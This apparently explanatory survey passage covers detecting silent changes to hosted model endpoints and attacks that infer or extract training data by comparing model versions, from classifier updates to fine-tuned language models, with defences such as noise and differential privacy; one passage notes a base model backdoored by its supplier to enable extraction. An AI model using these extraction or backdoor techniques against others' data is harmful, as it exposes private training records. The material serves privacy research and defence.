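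The team found many exact ties, which should be extremely rare, and attributed them to rounding and fluctuations from batching. To find them, an outsider sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints the team tried. The outsider then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and later samples each one three times to see whether the mix of answers has changed.

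On nine open models, this text-only test achieved an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost about $2.20 a year. The next best text-only test scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 at $67 a year, which is the basis for the claimed thirtyfold saving. The saving is only relative to other text-only tests, since log probability tracking is cheaper still if the API allows it.

About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. The sample left out endpoints averaging more than 50 cents per million tokens, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models. In an earlier trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, a hosting company, recorded the cause of one in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different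 model with 14 billion parameters. Provider records therefore confirmed at least one detection in this study, but none in the 2025 study.

B3IT depends on the temperature setting, which GPT-6 Astra lacks and which Anthropic removed from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. On models without this setting, a border input will probably reveal only larger changes.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every model, so it doesn't have to search for new ones after each revision. It sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then compares two rounds of answers by their energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different rounds, minus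 the average distance between answers within each of the two rounds. This is close to zero if nothing has changed.

Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to models on their own machines, including a new model version, different serving software and lower-precision parameters. Their method detected four of them in the next round of requests. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 rounds. The changes were larger than a single training step, so these results don't show whether the method could match B3IT on small revisions.

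### Checking what a reseller serves

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, who could substitute a cheaper one and keep the difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with five simple multiple-choice prompts, such as a request to pick a number or a colour. Models have persistent preferences when they choose "at random", and these preferences differ between models.

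The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a source known to be genuine, then 50 per prompt from the reseller. A standard chi-squared test compares the two sets for each prompt. A second formula combines the five results, giving most weight to the strongest evidence because some prompts won't distinguish a given pair of models.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, an audit of 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The 16 included neighbouring releases such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, so anyone with stored answers from several releases could use the same test to identify which of them is being served under a given name. In simulations with the stored answers, ten answers per prompt were enough to identify the right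 model 99.9 per cent of the time. However, an unknown revision would match none of the stored answers, and a dishonest reseller who recognised the test's five prompts could avoid detection by sending them to the genuine model.

### False alarms

Frequent testing will eventually produce a positive result by chance. An hourly test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint. A high threshold, such as the 12 standard deviations used in the 2025 field study, is one way to avoid this. Leshin and colleagues instead use a statistical method designed for repeated testing. They add up the evidence from successive rounds and declare a change only when the total passes a threshold.

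Hardware can cause a different kind of false alarm, in which the answers have changed but the model hasn't. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier. Leshin and colleagues also monitored an open model, Kimi K2, at several hosts in November 2025. It was perfectly stable at Moonshot, the company that made it, but at DeepInfra nearly every round registered as a change. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over a mixture of machines, since it is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours.

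Instructions added to a customer's request can also make a test reject a model that hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or hidden instructions. With minor changes, such as a line telling the model to be a helpful assistant, their test wrongly rejected Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31 per cent of audits. With major changes, such as an instruction to prefer the last option, it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time.

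A customer may want to know about any of these changes, because a new machine or a new hidden instruction can break an application as easily as a new model can. But those two kinds of change hinder an attacker who wants to learn about training data. A hardware change involves no update set, so an attacker who mistakes it for retraining will search the differences for information that isn't there. Checking whether an output lies in the space of outputs a known version can produce would help distinguish the cases, but this requires log probabilities.

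### What providers disclose

A statistical test is often unnecessary because the provider has published the date of the change. Anthropic gives every new version a new name, so it considers a change in the surrounding infrastructure the most likely cause if a model under an old fixed name starts to behave differently. OpenAI lists a dated snapshot for GPT-5.5 and many earlier models, but lists GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 only under undated names. It announces each update to chat-latest in its changelog, but the entry of October 7, 2026, for example, does not describe what changed in the model.

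Retirement schedules show how long an outsider can keep querying an old version. Unless safety or legal concerns require faster removal, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models, while previews may get only two weeks. Customers can look up the shutdown date automatically through the API. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems to fall short of its rule. The two GPT-4o snapshots that outsiders could still compare side by side will shut down on January 14, 2027.

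Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each current model. In early December 2026, customers could still use six versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model prevents researchers from comparing it with others, and retirement also prevents attackers from doing so.

OpenAI also tried a direct signal, a code called system_fingerprint that some models return with each answer. It represents the configuration of the provider's systems, and OpenAI suggested that customers use it to notice changes. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer sent four requests to one model and got the same code three times and a different one once. In *Más información sobre cómo usar la salida reproducible (versión preliminar)*, Microsoft warns that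 some variation in answers is common even when the code and the random seed are both the same.

### Customers and attackers run the same tests

Customers have good reasons to check whether a hosted model has changed. Leshin and colleagues point out that when a model changes silently, a customer's earlier safety tests may no longer apply to it. In 2025 the hidden instructions of xAI's Grok on the social network X changed in three incidents. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

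Detecting changes tells an attacker when a hosted model was revised. Someone who compares answers from January and June sees the combined effect of every revision in between. Someone who checks the endpoint for changes every hour can send a full set of probing inputs after each revision and compare the answers with those from the previous revision. Each comparison then covers fewer new training records, which should make it easier to work out what those records were. But an attacker with enough money could also send the full set every day, without first checking for changes.

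Providers can make detection harder by withdrawing log probabilities and temperature settings, which would mainly hide small revisions. A daily audit of GPT-6 Sol with the method of Miao and colleagues would cost about $13 a year and would probably reveal a wholesale replacement, though perhaps not a few steps of extra training. Hiding small revisions has some value, because they leave an attacker the fewest records to choose from, but it also keeps customers from seeing them, including faulty or malicious ones.

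Giving each version a fixed name and a published date avoids part of this conflict. Customers know when a version changes and can test the new one before they switch. An attacker also learns the date, but usually gets only snapshots that are months of changes apart.

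## Inferring the data used to update a classifier

An outsider who notices that a model has changed may want to know what new data it was trained on. Research on this question started with Salem and colleagues, who posted their work in 2019 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020. Earlier attacks on training data had mostly used a single version of a model. Salem and colleagues argued that the change in a classifier's answers between versions is itself an attack surface, and built four attacks to show it. Two of them target an update of a single record, one by inferring the record's label and the other by reconstructing the record itself. The other two attempt the same for updates of up to 100 records.

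### Why the change carries a trace of the new data

Suppose a very simple classifier, with one layer of weights, sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Its owner trains it for one step on a new photograph of a horse, which the model had rated 0.2 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.5 horse. A perfect answer would have been 0, 0 and 1, so the training step lowers the cat and dog scores and raises the horse score, each in proportion to its error. The model uses the same weights for every photograph, so the step also changes the scores, or logits, of photographs that the owner did not train on:

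change in logits = η × s × (−0.2, −0.3, +0.5)

Here η is the size of the training step, and s is the similarity between the new photograph and the other one (the sum of the products of their features). An attacker who sends two photographs of their own before and after the update might see this:

| Attacker's photograph | η × s | Cat, dog, horse before | Cat, dog, horse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the new one | 0.4 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.400 | 0.268, 0.258, 0.474 |
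| Not very similar | 0.04 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.599, 0.298, 0.103 |

The probability of "horse" rises for both photographs, which reveals the new photograph's label. It rises much more for the first, mainly because that photograph is more similar to the new one. If the attacker sends 100 photographs instead of two, the pattern of large and small changes gives a rough idea of what the new photograph looks like.

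In a network with many layers, training changes all of them at once, and no formula this simple connects the differences to the record. Salem and colleagues therefore trained a second network to learn the connection from examples.

### Practising on simulated updates

The attacker queries the target with a probing set of 100 random records before and after the update. For a ten-class model, this gives 1,000 differences, one per class for each record. To infer the update data from them, the attacker needs examples of differences caused by known records, and can't get these from the target. So the attacker trains a shadow model on similar data and makes 10,000 updated copies of it, training each copy further on a different small batch of records. Querying the shadow model and every copy with the probing set gives 10,000 sets of differences, each paired with the records that caused it.

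The attack network learns from these pairs. Its encoder compresses the 1,000 numbers to 128 and then to 64, and its decoder turns those 64 into a label, a mix of labels or a reconstructed record, depending on the attack. Once the network is trained, the attacker feeds it the difference measured on the real target. The shadow model and the target have different parameters, so the attack depends on the same update leaving a similar pattern in both.

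Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on three datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The third dataset records how many Instagram users checked in at each of 19,215 places in New York during each hour of the week, and the classifier assigns each place to one of eight categories. For each dataset, the team updated the target model in 1,000 different ways and attacked each updated model.

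### Updates of one record

For an update of a single record, label inference worked very well on two of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of inferred label | Accuracy of random guessing | Extra error of the reconstruction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins | 0.97 | about 0.29 | 114.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | about 0.10 | 107.1% |
| MNIST | 0.68 | about 0.10 | 22% |

Accuracy is lower on MNIST, perhaps because digits are easy to classify. If the model already classifies a new digit correctly with high confidence, there is little error to correct, so the update may change the model only slightly.

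The last column covers reconstructing the record. The attacker first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record to a short list of numbers and then restores it, and uses the restoring half as the starting point for the attack's decoder. Salem and colleagues measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original record and the reconstruction. As a baseline, they picked a random record with the correct label from the attacker's own data. On CIFAR-10 this baseline had about twice the error of the attack, so the attack was recovering something about the particular photograph as well as its class. On MNIST the gain was smaller because images of the same digit look so alike that a random one is already a fair guess.

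The autoencoder limits how accurate the reconstructions can be. Its error was 0.0043 when it compressed and restored the original CIFAR-10 photographs, while the attack, which had no access to them, had an error of 0.014. For the check-ins, the gap was proportionally smaller, with an error of 0.51 for the autoencoder and 0.68 for the attack.

### Updates of 100 records

When a model is updated with 100 new records, the attacker can try to estimate the share in each class. Salem and colleagues scored these estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. They also measured how often the attack correctly identified the most frequent label. As a baseline, they used the label mix of another random batch of the same size.

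| Dataset | Label mix: error of baseline ÷ error of attack | Most frequent label: accuracy of attack ÷ accuracy of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Check-ins | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1.5 |

The first column overstates the attack's success because its baseline, another random batch, is a poor guess. Both batches deviate from the average by chance, and the two deviations add up. On a balanced ten-class dataset, guessing 10 per cent for every class would roughly halve the baseline's error without any queries. That accounts for about all of the gain on MNIST and most of the gain on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack also named the most frequent label correctly 29 per cent of the time, which is better evidence because guessing equal shares doesn't help identify that label.

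The check-in result needs similar caution. The attack correctly identified the most frequent category 89 per cent of the time, but the categories differ in size, and the largest is likely to be the most frequent in a random batch. An attacker who always guessed the largest category would often be right, and the published comparison doesn't include that baseline.

Reconstructing all 100 records is the most ambitious of the four attacks. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. These generators have a habit of producing a few convincing records over and over. Salem and colleagues countered this by adding a "best match" penalty during training on the simulated updates:

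Σₓ min ‖x̂ − x‖²

For each true record x in the update set, the penalty counts only the distance to the closest generated record x̂. A generator that produced one good image 100 times would leave most of the true records without a close match, so its penalty would be high. After training, the attacker generates 20,000 records, sorts them into 100 clusters and keeps the record nearest the centre of each.

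Salem and colleagues compared the attack with two baselines. The first applied the same clustering to the attacker's own data and ignored the target. Its error was higher than the attack's by 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, 22 per cent on MNIST and 25 per cent on the check-ins. The second replaced each new record with the average of its class, and its error was higher by 60.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, 5.5 per cent on MNIST and 14 per cent on the check-ins. This second baseline has an advantage because it uses the label of each new record, which a real attacker wouldn't know, but the 5.5 per cent gain on MNIST is still small. On CIFAR-10, the generated images closest to a photograph of an aeroplane showed a blurry aeroplane against a blue background. An outsider would learn what kind of picture the owner had added but would not get a usable copy of it.

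### Relaxing the assumptions

The conditions in these experiments favored the attacker, who knew the target's architecture, had data from the same source and received the full list of probabilities. The owner trained only on the new records and made one pass through them, so an update with one record was a single training step.

Salem and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions and found that knowing the architecture mattered little. When they removed a layer from the shadow model for the check-ins and halved the size of the other hidden layers, performance fell by less than 2 per cent. The single pass had helped the owner, because the attacker's estimates of the label mix improved by 25.4 per cent when the number of passes rose from two to ten.

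The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the update either, at least when there are only two possible sizes. Salem and colleagues trained the reconstruction attack on a mixture of 10-record and 100-record updates, and it always identified the right size when the real update had 100 records. The error rose by at most 5.6 per cent. The attack that estimates the label mix was more sensitive to update size. It worked on updates of 10 records after training on updates of 100, but did much worse on updates of 100 after training on updates of 10.

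More probes improve the attacks only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, cutting the probing set from 100 to 10 reduced performance by 71 per cent for single-record reconstruction but only 9 per cent for label inference. Using 1,000 or 10,000 probes improved the attacks by at most 3.5 per cent.

The attacks lost more accuracy when the shadow model's data came from a different source. With a shadow model trained on check-ins from Los Angeles, the accuracy of single-record label inference in New York fell from 0.97 to 0.89, and the error of single-record reconstruction rose from 0.68 to 1.1. For updates of 100 records, the reconstruction error rose from 0.64 to 0.73, which was still 10 per cent better than the clustering baseline but no better than the class average. Accuracy on the most frequent category stayed at 0.89, as one might expect if the attack mostly named a category common in both cities.

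*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) also suggests that the attacker's own data matters. It studies a different attack, which reconstructs training data from a network's parameters, and finds that success depends strongly on knowing the data's range. When the researchers trained the network on shifted images, the best reconstruction kept only vague features of a few of them.

Salem and colleagues did not test updates of more than 100 records or updates that mix old data with new. They also studied only continued training. Retraining from scratch introduces random differences that could easily hide the effect of one record. They did not try the attack on an API that returns only labels, where a small update would probably leave the labels of most of the 100 probes unchanged. A service would be most exposed to these attacks if it returned full probabilities and frequently trained on small batches,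 such as the day's corrections from its users.

### Repeating the reconstruction on larger models

Little later work has repeated these attacks on larger classifiers. The main exception is *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks ten methods for reconstructing training data and shares two authors with the original study. It includes the reconstruction of 100 new records, but not the label attacks. The five target models classified photographs of 1,000 people's faces. Three were older kinds of image network (VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18), and two were transformers (Swin and MAE), the type of network now widely used for both images and text.

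Wen and colleagues measured coverage as well as accuracy. For each reconstruction they found the most similar original, then counted how many different originals came up. Coverage of 5 per cent means that all 100 reconstructions were closest to just five of the new photographs. The table shows coverage for models first trained on 1,000 or 20,000 photographs:

| Model | Coverage, 1,000 photographs | Coverage, 20,000 photographs |
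|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18% | 5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28% | 8% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 20% |
| Swin | 41% | 13% |
| MAE | 33% | 7% |

All five models leaked less variety when the original training set was larger, though the decline was uneven at intermediate sizes. On CIFAR-10 there was no clear trend. The transformers were no safer than the older networks, and Swin had the highest coverage of all after training on 1,000 photographs. But coverage counts even poor likenesses as matches, and the likenesses were poor, with averages between 0.17 and 0.31 for the models in the table on a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical.

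None of the ten attacks reproduced a dataset exactly. Wen and colleagues question whether such methods extract private information or just fill in plausible examples from the attacker's own data. The evidence so far suggests that attacks reconstructing 100 records at once often do the latter. The single-record results are harder to explain that way, but nobody seems to have repeated them on a large modern classifier.

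More recent research applies the same idea to other kinds of model. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) compares an image generator before and after further training, and uses the difference to steer it towards the new images. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares the output probabilities of language models to recover facts added to them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also finds traces of the new training data in language models, but needs access to their internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model don't have. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) infers which class a provider has removed from a classifier, which shows that deletion can leave a trace too.

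### Noise, differential privacy and new labels

A provider can add noise to each answer but not directly to the difference between two versions, because it doesn't know which inputs an attacker will send or when. When Salem and colleagues added random noise to each answer, it reduced the accuracy of single-record label inference on CIFAR-10 by 17 per cent but did not affect the reconstruction of 100 records.

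If a provider draws new noise for every request, an attacker can average it out by repeating each query. If the noise depends only on the input, it cancels out when the attacker subtracts the old version's output from the new version's. To avoid both problems, the noise would have to stay fixed for each input within a version and change between versions.

Salem and colleagues expected differential privacy to weaken their attacks and make the model somewhat less accurate, but did not test this. Wen and colleagues later tested differential privacy against the reconstruction of 100 records, with mixed results. They measured the distance between the real and reconstructed sets of faces, with larger distances meaning worse reconstructions. For a VGG16 model first trained on 1,000 photographs, differential privacy raised the distance from 192 to 329. For one trained on 20,000, it lowered the distance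 from 260 to 177, so the attack apparently did better against the protected model. This difference is probably due more to the attack being erratic than to differential privacy.

Differential privacy can also fail when a new record belongs to a class the model didn't have before, because the update may add that class to the list of possible answers. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, give the example of a medical classifier whose labels are "Healthy" and "Type 1". If one new patient's record adds the label "Type 2", anyone who knows about that patient can tell with certainty whether the record was in the update. The attacker needs no shadow model, and training the weights with differential privacy doesn't prevent the attack. Without the patient's record, the new label would have had a probability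 of zero, so no finite ε can satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

Tobaben and colleagues propose two remedies. A provider can use a differentially private method to decide which labels to release, but this uses part of the privacy budget, leaving less for training the weights. Alternatively, it can take its labels from a large public list drawn up without looking at the data, and either drop any record whose label isn't on the list or give it a related label from the list. A clinic could then include every recognised type of diabetes from the start, whether or not any of its patients had it.

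## Extracting text by comparing two versions of a language model

A language model can reveal the records behind an update more directly than a classifier can, because it outputs the same kind of material it was trained on. If a provider trains a language model on new messages, phrases from those messages should become more probable, so an attacker with access to the versions before and after the update can look for the phrases whose probability rose most. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues developed a method for doing this in 2020. Their attacker needs no shadow models or data resembling the update set, but must see the full list of probabilities from both versions.

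### Scoring a phrase

The differential score of a phrase is the rise in each token's probability from the old version M to the new version M′, added up over the phrase. Each probability takes the preceding tokens as given:

DS = Σ [M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

The relative differential score divides each token's rise by its old probability before adding. For a phrase of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

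| Token | Old probability | New probability | Rise | Rise ÷ old probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.500 | 25 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.800 | 80 |
| Whole phrase | | | 1.301 | 106 |

The first token adds almost nothing to either score because a sentence can begin in many ways. The new version reveals the phrase only after someone enters the beginning of it.

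The relative score helps when a provider retrains from scratch, because different random starting values shift the probabilities of common words. Suppose a common word rises by chance from 0.40 to 0.55, while a rare name from the new data rises from 0.001 to 0.05. The common word has the higher simple score (0.15 against 0.049), but the name has a much higher relative score (49 against 0.375). Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found the relative score more robust to this noise. Its weakness is that a token whose probability drifts from one in ten million to one in a million adds 9 to the score, even though the change may mean nothing.

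A score is hard to interpret on its own, so the team also defined a phrase's differential rank as the number of phrases of the same length with a higher score. The most exposed phrase has rank 0.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different five-token phrases, far too many to score. The team used beam search, which builds phrases one token at a time and keeps only the most promising. It starts with all 10,000 single tokens and scores every possible second token after each of them. It keeps the best 5,000 of the resulting 100 million pairs, extends those by every possible third token, keeps the best 2,500, and so on. One query returns the probabilities of all 10,000 continuations of a phrase, so a search for five-token phrases takes 18,751 queries to each version.

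Starting wide matters. The phrase in the table would rank poorly after one token but well after two, and it survives because the search discards nothing at the first step. A phrase with a weak stretch in the middle can still drop out. The best results also tend to share the same opening words, so the team divided the first tokens into groups and searched each group separately to get more variety. (Swapping the two versions turns the same procedure into a search for text that a provider has deleted.)

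### Planted phrases

In the first experiments, the team planted five-token phrases, known as canaries, so that they knew what the search should find. These phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", did not occur in the original data. The team trained the old version on the original data, and the new version from scratch on the same data plus some copies of one canary.

The original data came from Penn Treebank (about 900,000 tokens), a set of Reddit comments (20 million), and Wikitext-103 (103 million). Most of the models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The team also trained a small transformer on the Reddit comments.

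In most tests, the planted phrase had the highest score of anything the search found. The table gives the simple differential scores on the two larger collections. The maximum score for five tokens is 5. Phrases of rare words used only the least common fifth of the vocabulary, while mixed phrases took one word from each fifth.

| Data and model | Rare words, 1 token in 1 million | Mixed words, 1 in 1 million | Rare words, more copies | Mixed words, more copies |
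|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, recurrent | 2.83 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 3.04 |
| Reddit, transformer | 3.22 | 0.39 | 3.97 | 3.25 |
| Wikitext-103, recurrent | 1.39 | 0.25 | 3.81 | 3.02 |

In the last two columns the phrase made up one token in 100,000 on Reddit and one in 200,000 on Wikitext-103.

The attack can recover a phrase that makes up about one token in a million, but at that frequency the results are strong only for unusual wording. That frequency corresponds to five copies of the phrase in the Reddit data and 20 in Wikitext-103, so these tests don't show that an attacker could recover a sentence that someone wrote once.

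An earlier attack suggests how much the second version helps. It used a single version of a similar recurrent network and failed to recover the middle token of a five-token phrase, even when given the other four. That phrase was about twice as frequent as one that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered in full without any hint.

### Newsgroup messages

For a more realistic test, the team retrained the Reddit models with messages from one of two online discussion groups added to the data. The hockey group supplied about 184,000 tokens, equal to 1 per cent of the original data, and the Middle Eastern politics group supplied 430,000.

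The search used no prior knowledge of either subject. Its top phrases for the hockey group included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff", along with some unrelated to the sport, such as "Intention you lecture me". An outsider could easily have guessed from these results what the provider had added.

An attacker who doesn't have the original messages can't use the relative scores to tell which phrases someone actually wrote. "Little resistance was offered" appears 12 times in the politics messages and scored 22.2, while "Arab governments invaded Turkey" never appears in them and scored 22.6. The search also produced "Saudi troops surrounded village", where the closest real text was "our troops surrounded village".

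The results were better when the attacker could guess how a sentence began. "Turkey searched an American plane" occurs six times in the politics messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search comparing the two versions missed the sentence without a prompt, but ranked it second when given the word "Turkey". With the same prompt, a search of the new version alone didn't have it among the top 10,000 results. That search needed the sentence's first three words to rank it in the top 100.

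That was the most favourable of the four sentences the team tried. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, ranked 789th when the attacker supplied the first two words and 56th with the first three. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" occurs twice, and the attacker had to supply five of its six words to bring it near the top. Common words in the middle of a sentence lower its rank because a word like "the" is about as likely after the update as before, so it adds little to the score.

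The team also compared the two approaches over many extracted phrases. They built one simple word-sequence model from the Reddit comments and another from the newsgroup messages, then checked which gave each phrase a higher probability. Phrases from the two-version search fitted the newsgroup model better. When the team had retrained from scratch, phrases from the old version alone hardly differed from those from the new version alone. After continued training on the messages, the new version alone also began to reveal them, so the attacker has less need of the old version in that case.

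### Four ways to reduce the leak

**Adding harmless data.** Making an update much larger with harmless data did almost nothing to hide sensitive messages when the team retrained the model from scratch. A mixed-word phrase making up one token in 100,000 scored 3.04 both with no extra data and with a harmless addition as large as the original dataset. In continued training, the extra data protected some real phrases much more than others. The relative score of "Little resistance was offered" fell from 215 to 6, while that of "Center for Policy Research", which appears 93 times, mostly in email signatures, fell only from 277 to 118.

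The provider can train on the sensitive data first, add **a second round of training** on public data, and release only the final model. In one test on Reddit data, this cut a planted phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26. It looks like the least burdensome of the four defenses, though the evidence is limited to one phrase at two frequencies, and it works only if outsiders cannot query the intermediate version.

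One defense is to return fewer probabilities. The team tested this by letting the attacker see all of the old version's probabilities but only those of the most likely tokens from the new one. The shorter the list, the less the extracted phrases resembled the newsgroup messages. The measure protected retrained models better than those with continued training. The provider's customers would not normally use the missing probabilities, since a keyboard shows only three suggestions.

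On Penn Treebank with 50 copies of a rare-word phrase, training with differential privacy at ε = 5 cut the phrase's score from 3.94 to 0.00045, and even a very loose ε = 111 cut it to 0.0021. But the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from about 23 per cent to 12 and 13 per cent, and the damaged models mostly predicted the most common word of the right kind. They had learned too little to leak much. The formal guarantee was also very weak because it covered one sequence at a time. For 50 copies at ε = 5, the combined ε is 250, which permits almost any change.

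### The same kind of model on a phone

The Reddit network had a realistic size and vocabulary (10,000) for a phone keyboard. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard app and found a recurrent network with a vocabulary of 9,502 words. Google improves this model by having phones train it on what their owners type and send back the changed parameters.

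Suliman and Leith simulated such updates with text messages and compared the parameters before and after. In the last layer, the values for typed words moved in one direction and nearly all the others moved in the opposite direction, which revealed the typed words. To put these words in order, the attack has the updated model generate sentences from them, then ranks the sentences by how much less surprising the update made them. This ranking is similar to the relative differential score. But the attack needs the model's parameters, and only Google's server receives an individual phone's update, so no customer could carry it out with queries.

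*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that all of Gboard's neural next-word models now have differential privacy guarantees, and that Google will require them for future launches. These guarantees limit what someone can learn from the finished models on the phones, which is the threat the Microsoft team studied. They protect less against a server that inspects each update as it arrives. Google evidently found the loss of accuracy acceptable for this product, which suggests that the Penn Treebank result overstates the loss for a provider with far more data.

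### Larger models and their public base versions

Chat models are hundreds of times larger than any model in the 2020 experiments. Most recent research compares a publicly available base model with a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further for a particular purpose. The attacker can download the base model, so they only need to query the fine-tuned version.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) tested an adapted form of the Microsoft search on two models with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one on 3,000 programming tasks and the other on 3,000 maths problems, each paired with its solution. The attacker already had one half of each pair and tried to extract the other.

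They also built their own method, DDE. It gets an answer from the fine-tuned model and marks each point where the chosen token had a probability below 0.8. At up to ten of these points, the fine-tuned model generates an alternative answer starting with the second most likely token, and the base model continues from the same points. DDE keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers, the one most like the base model's and the one least like the rest. The table shows how closely each method's output matched the real text, measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score where 1 means identical.

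| What the attacker had and wanted | Plain questions | Microsoft search | DDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task, wanted solution | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Maths problem, wanted solution | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| Programming solution, wanted task | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Maths solution, wanted problem | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.227 |

The gains over asking the fine-tuned model directly are small, and the Microsoft search took 6.4 times as much computation to get them. Comparing the two models may also contribute little to these gains. In a smaller maths test, DDE scored 0.465 with the correct base model, 0.463 with Google's Gemma and 0.455 with ChatGLM3, a Chinese model, while asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 0.387. If the method worked mainly by isolating what fine-tuning had changed, using the wrong base model should have lowered the score much more.

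A high overlap also doesn't prove that text leaked, because two correct solutions to the same problem will look alike. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, before any fine-tuning, base models already produced text whose best matches with a set of financial instructions scored between 41 and 56 on a BLEU scale of 100. Li and Wang's comparison has no such figure for the untouched base model, so the reader can't tell how much of the 0.676 was already there.

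In the preliminary test, a model fine-tuned on general instructions was prompted with 10,000 of them, and none of its answers matched the training text exactly. When given the true text up to a certain point, however, the model predicted the next token correctly 83 per cent of the time. A single different word near the start, such as "Here's" in place of a line of code, changes the rest of the answer. The fine-tuned model probably retains much of its training data, although many of the correctly predicted tokens would be easy for any competent model to predict.

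Extraction is harder for an attacker with less access. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) considers an attacker who sees only a model's replies and wants to recover the questions it was trained to answer. It finds that existing extraction attacks don't apply in this setting. Its own attack succeeds because the base model's supplier planted a backdoor in the model before the customer fine-tuned it.

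### Checking a suspected text

Testing a guess is much easier than finding a phrase from nothing. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) run a candidate text once through the fine-tuned model and once through its base. Using only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is wrong, they measure how the correct token's log probability changes from the base model to the fine-tuned one, then divide the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls. For example, changes of +0.9, +0.4 and −0.2 give (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 6.5. A high value suggests that the text was in the training data.

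The method ignores correct predictions because they provide little evidence of what the model trained on. Training on a text raises each correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so a token already at 0.95 gets only a small increase, while one at 0.05 gets a large one.

On GPT-2 fine-tuned with encyclopedia articles, the test identified 66.3 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The best earlier method identified 17.5 per cent. The result is strong, but the test's usefulness depends on the attacker having good candidates. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training data, the test would correctly identify 663 and wrongly flag about 990 others.

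The test's success depends heavily on how the owner fine-tunes the model. On news articles, at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it found 99.0 per cent of the training texts when Ilić and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, but 17.6 per cent when they trained only a small LoRA correction. For GPT-2 the figures were 82.6 and 1.5 per cent. They tried only one LoRA setting, so others might leak more. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also finds that using the base model strengthens attacks on LoRA versions when the attacker has full copies of both.

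The results also depend on the subject of the data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) includes a simpler comparison with the base model among its tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the comparison identified 19 to 35 per cent of news items, depending on the model, but only about 2 per cent of healthcare records, barely better than guessing.

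### Topic or record

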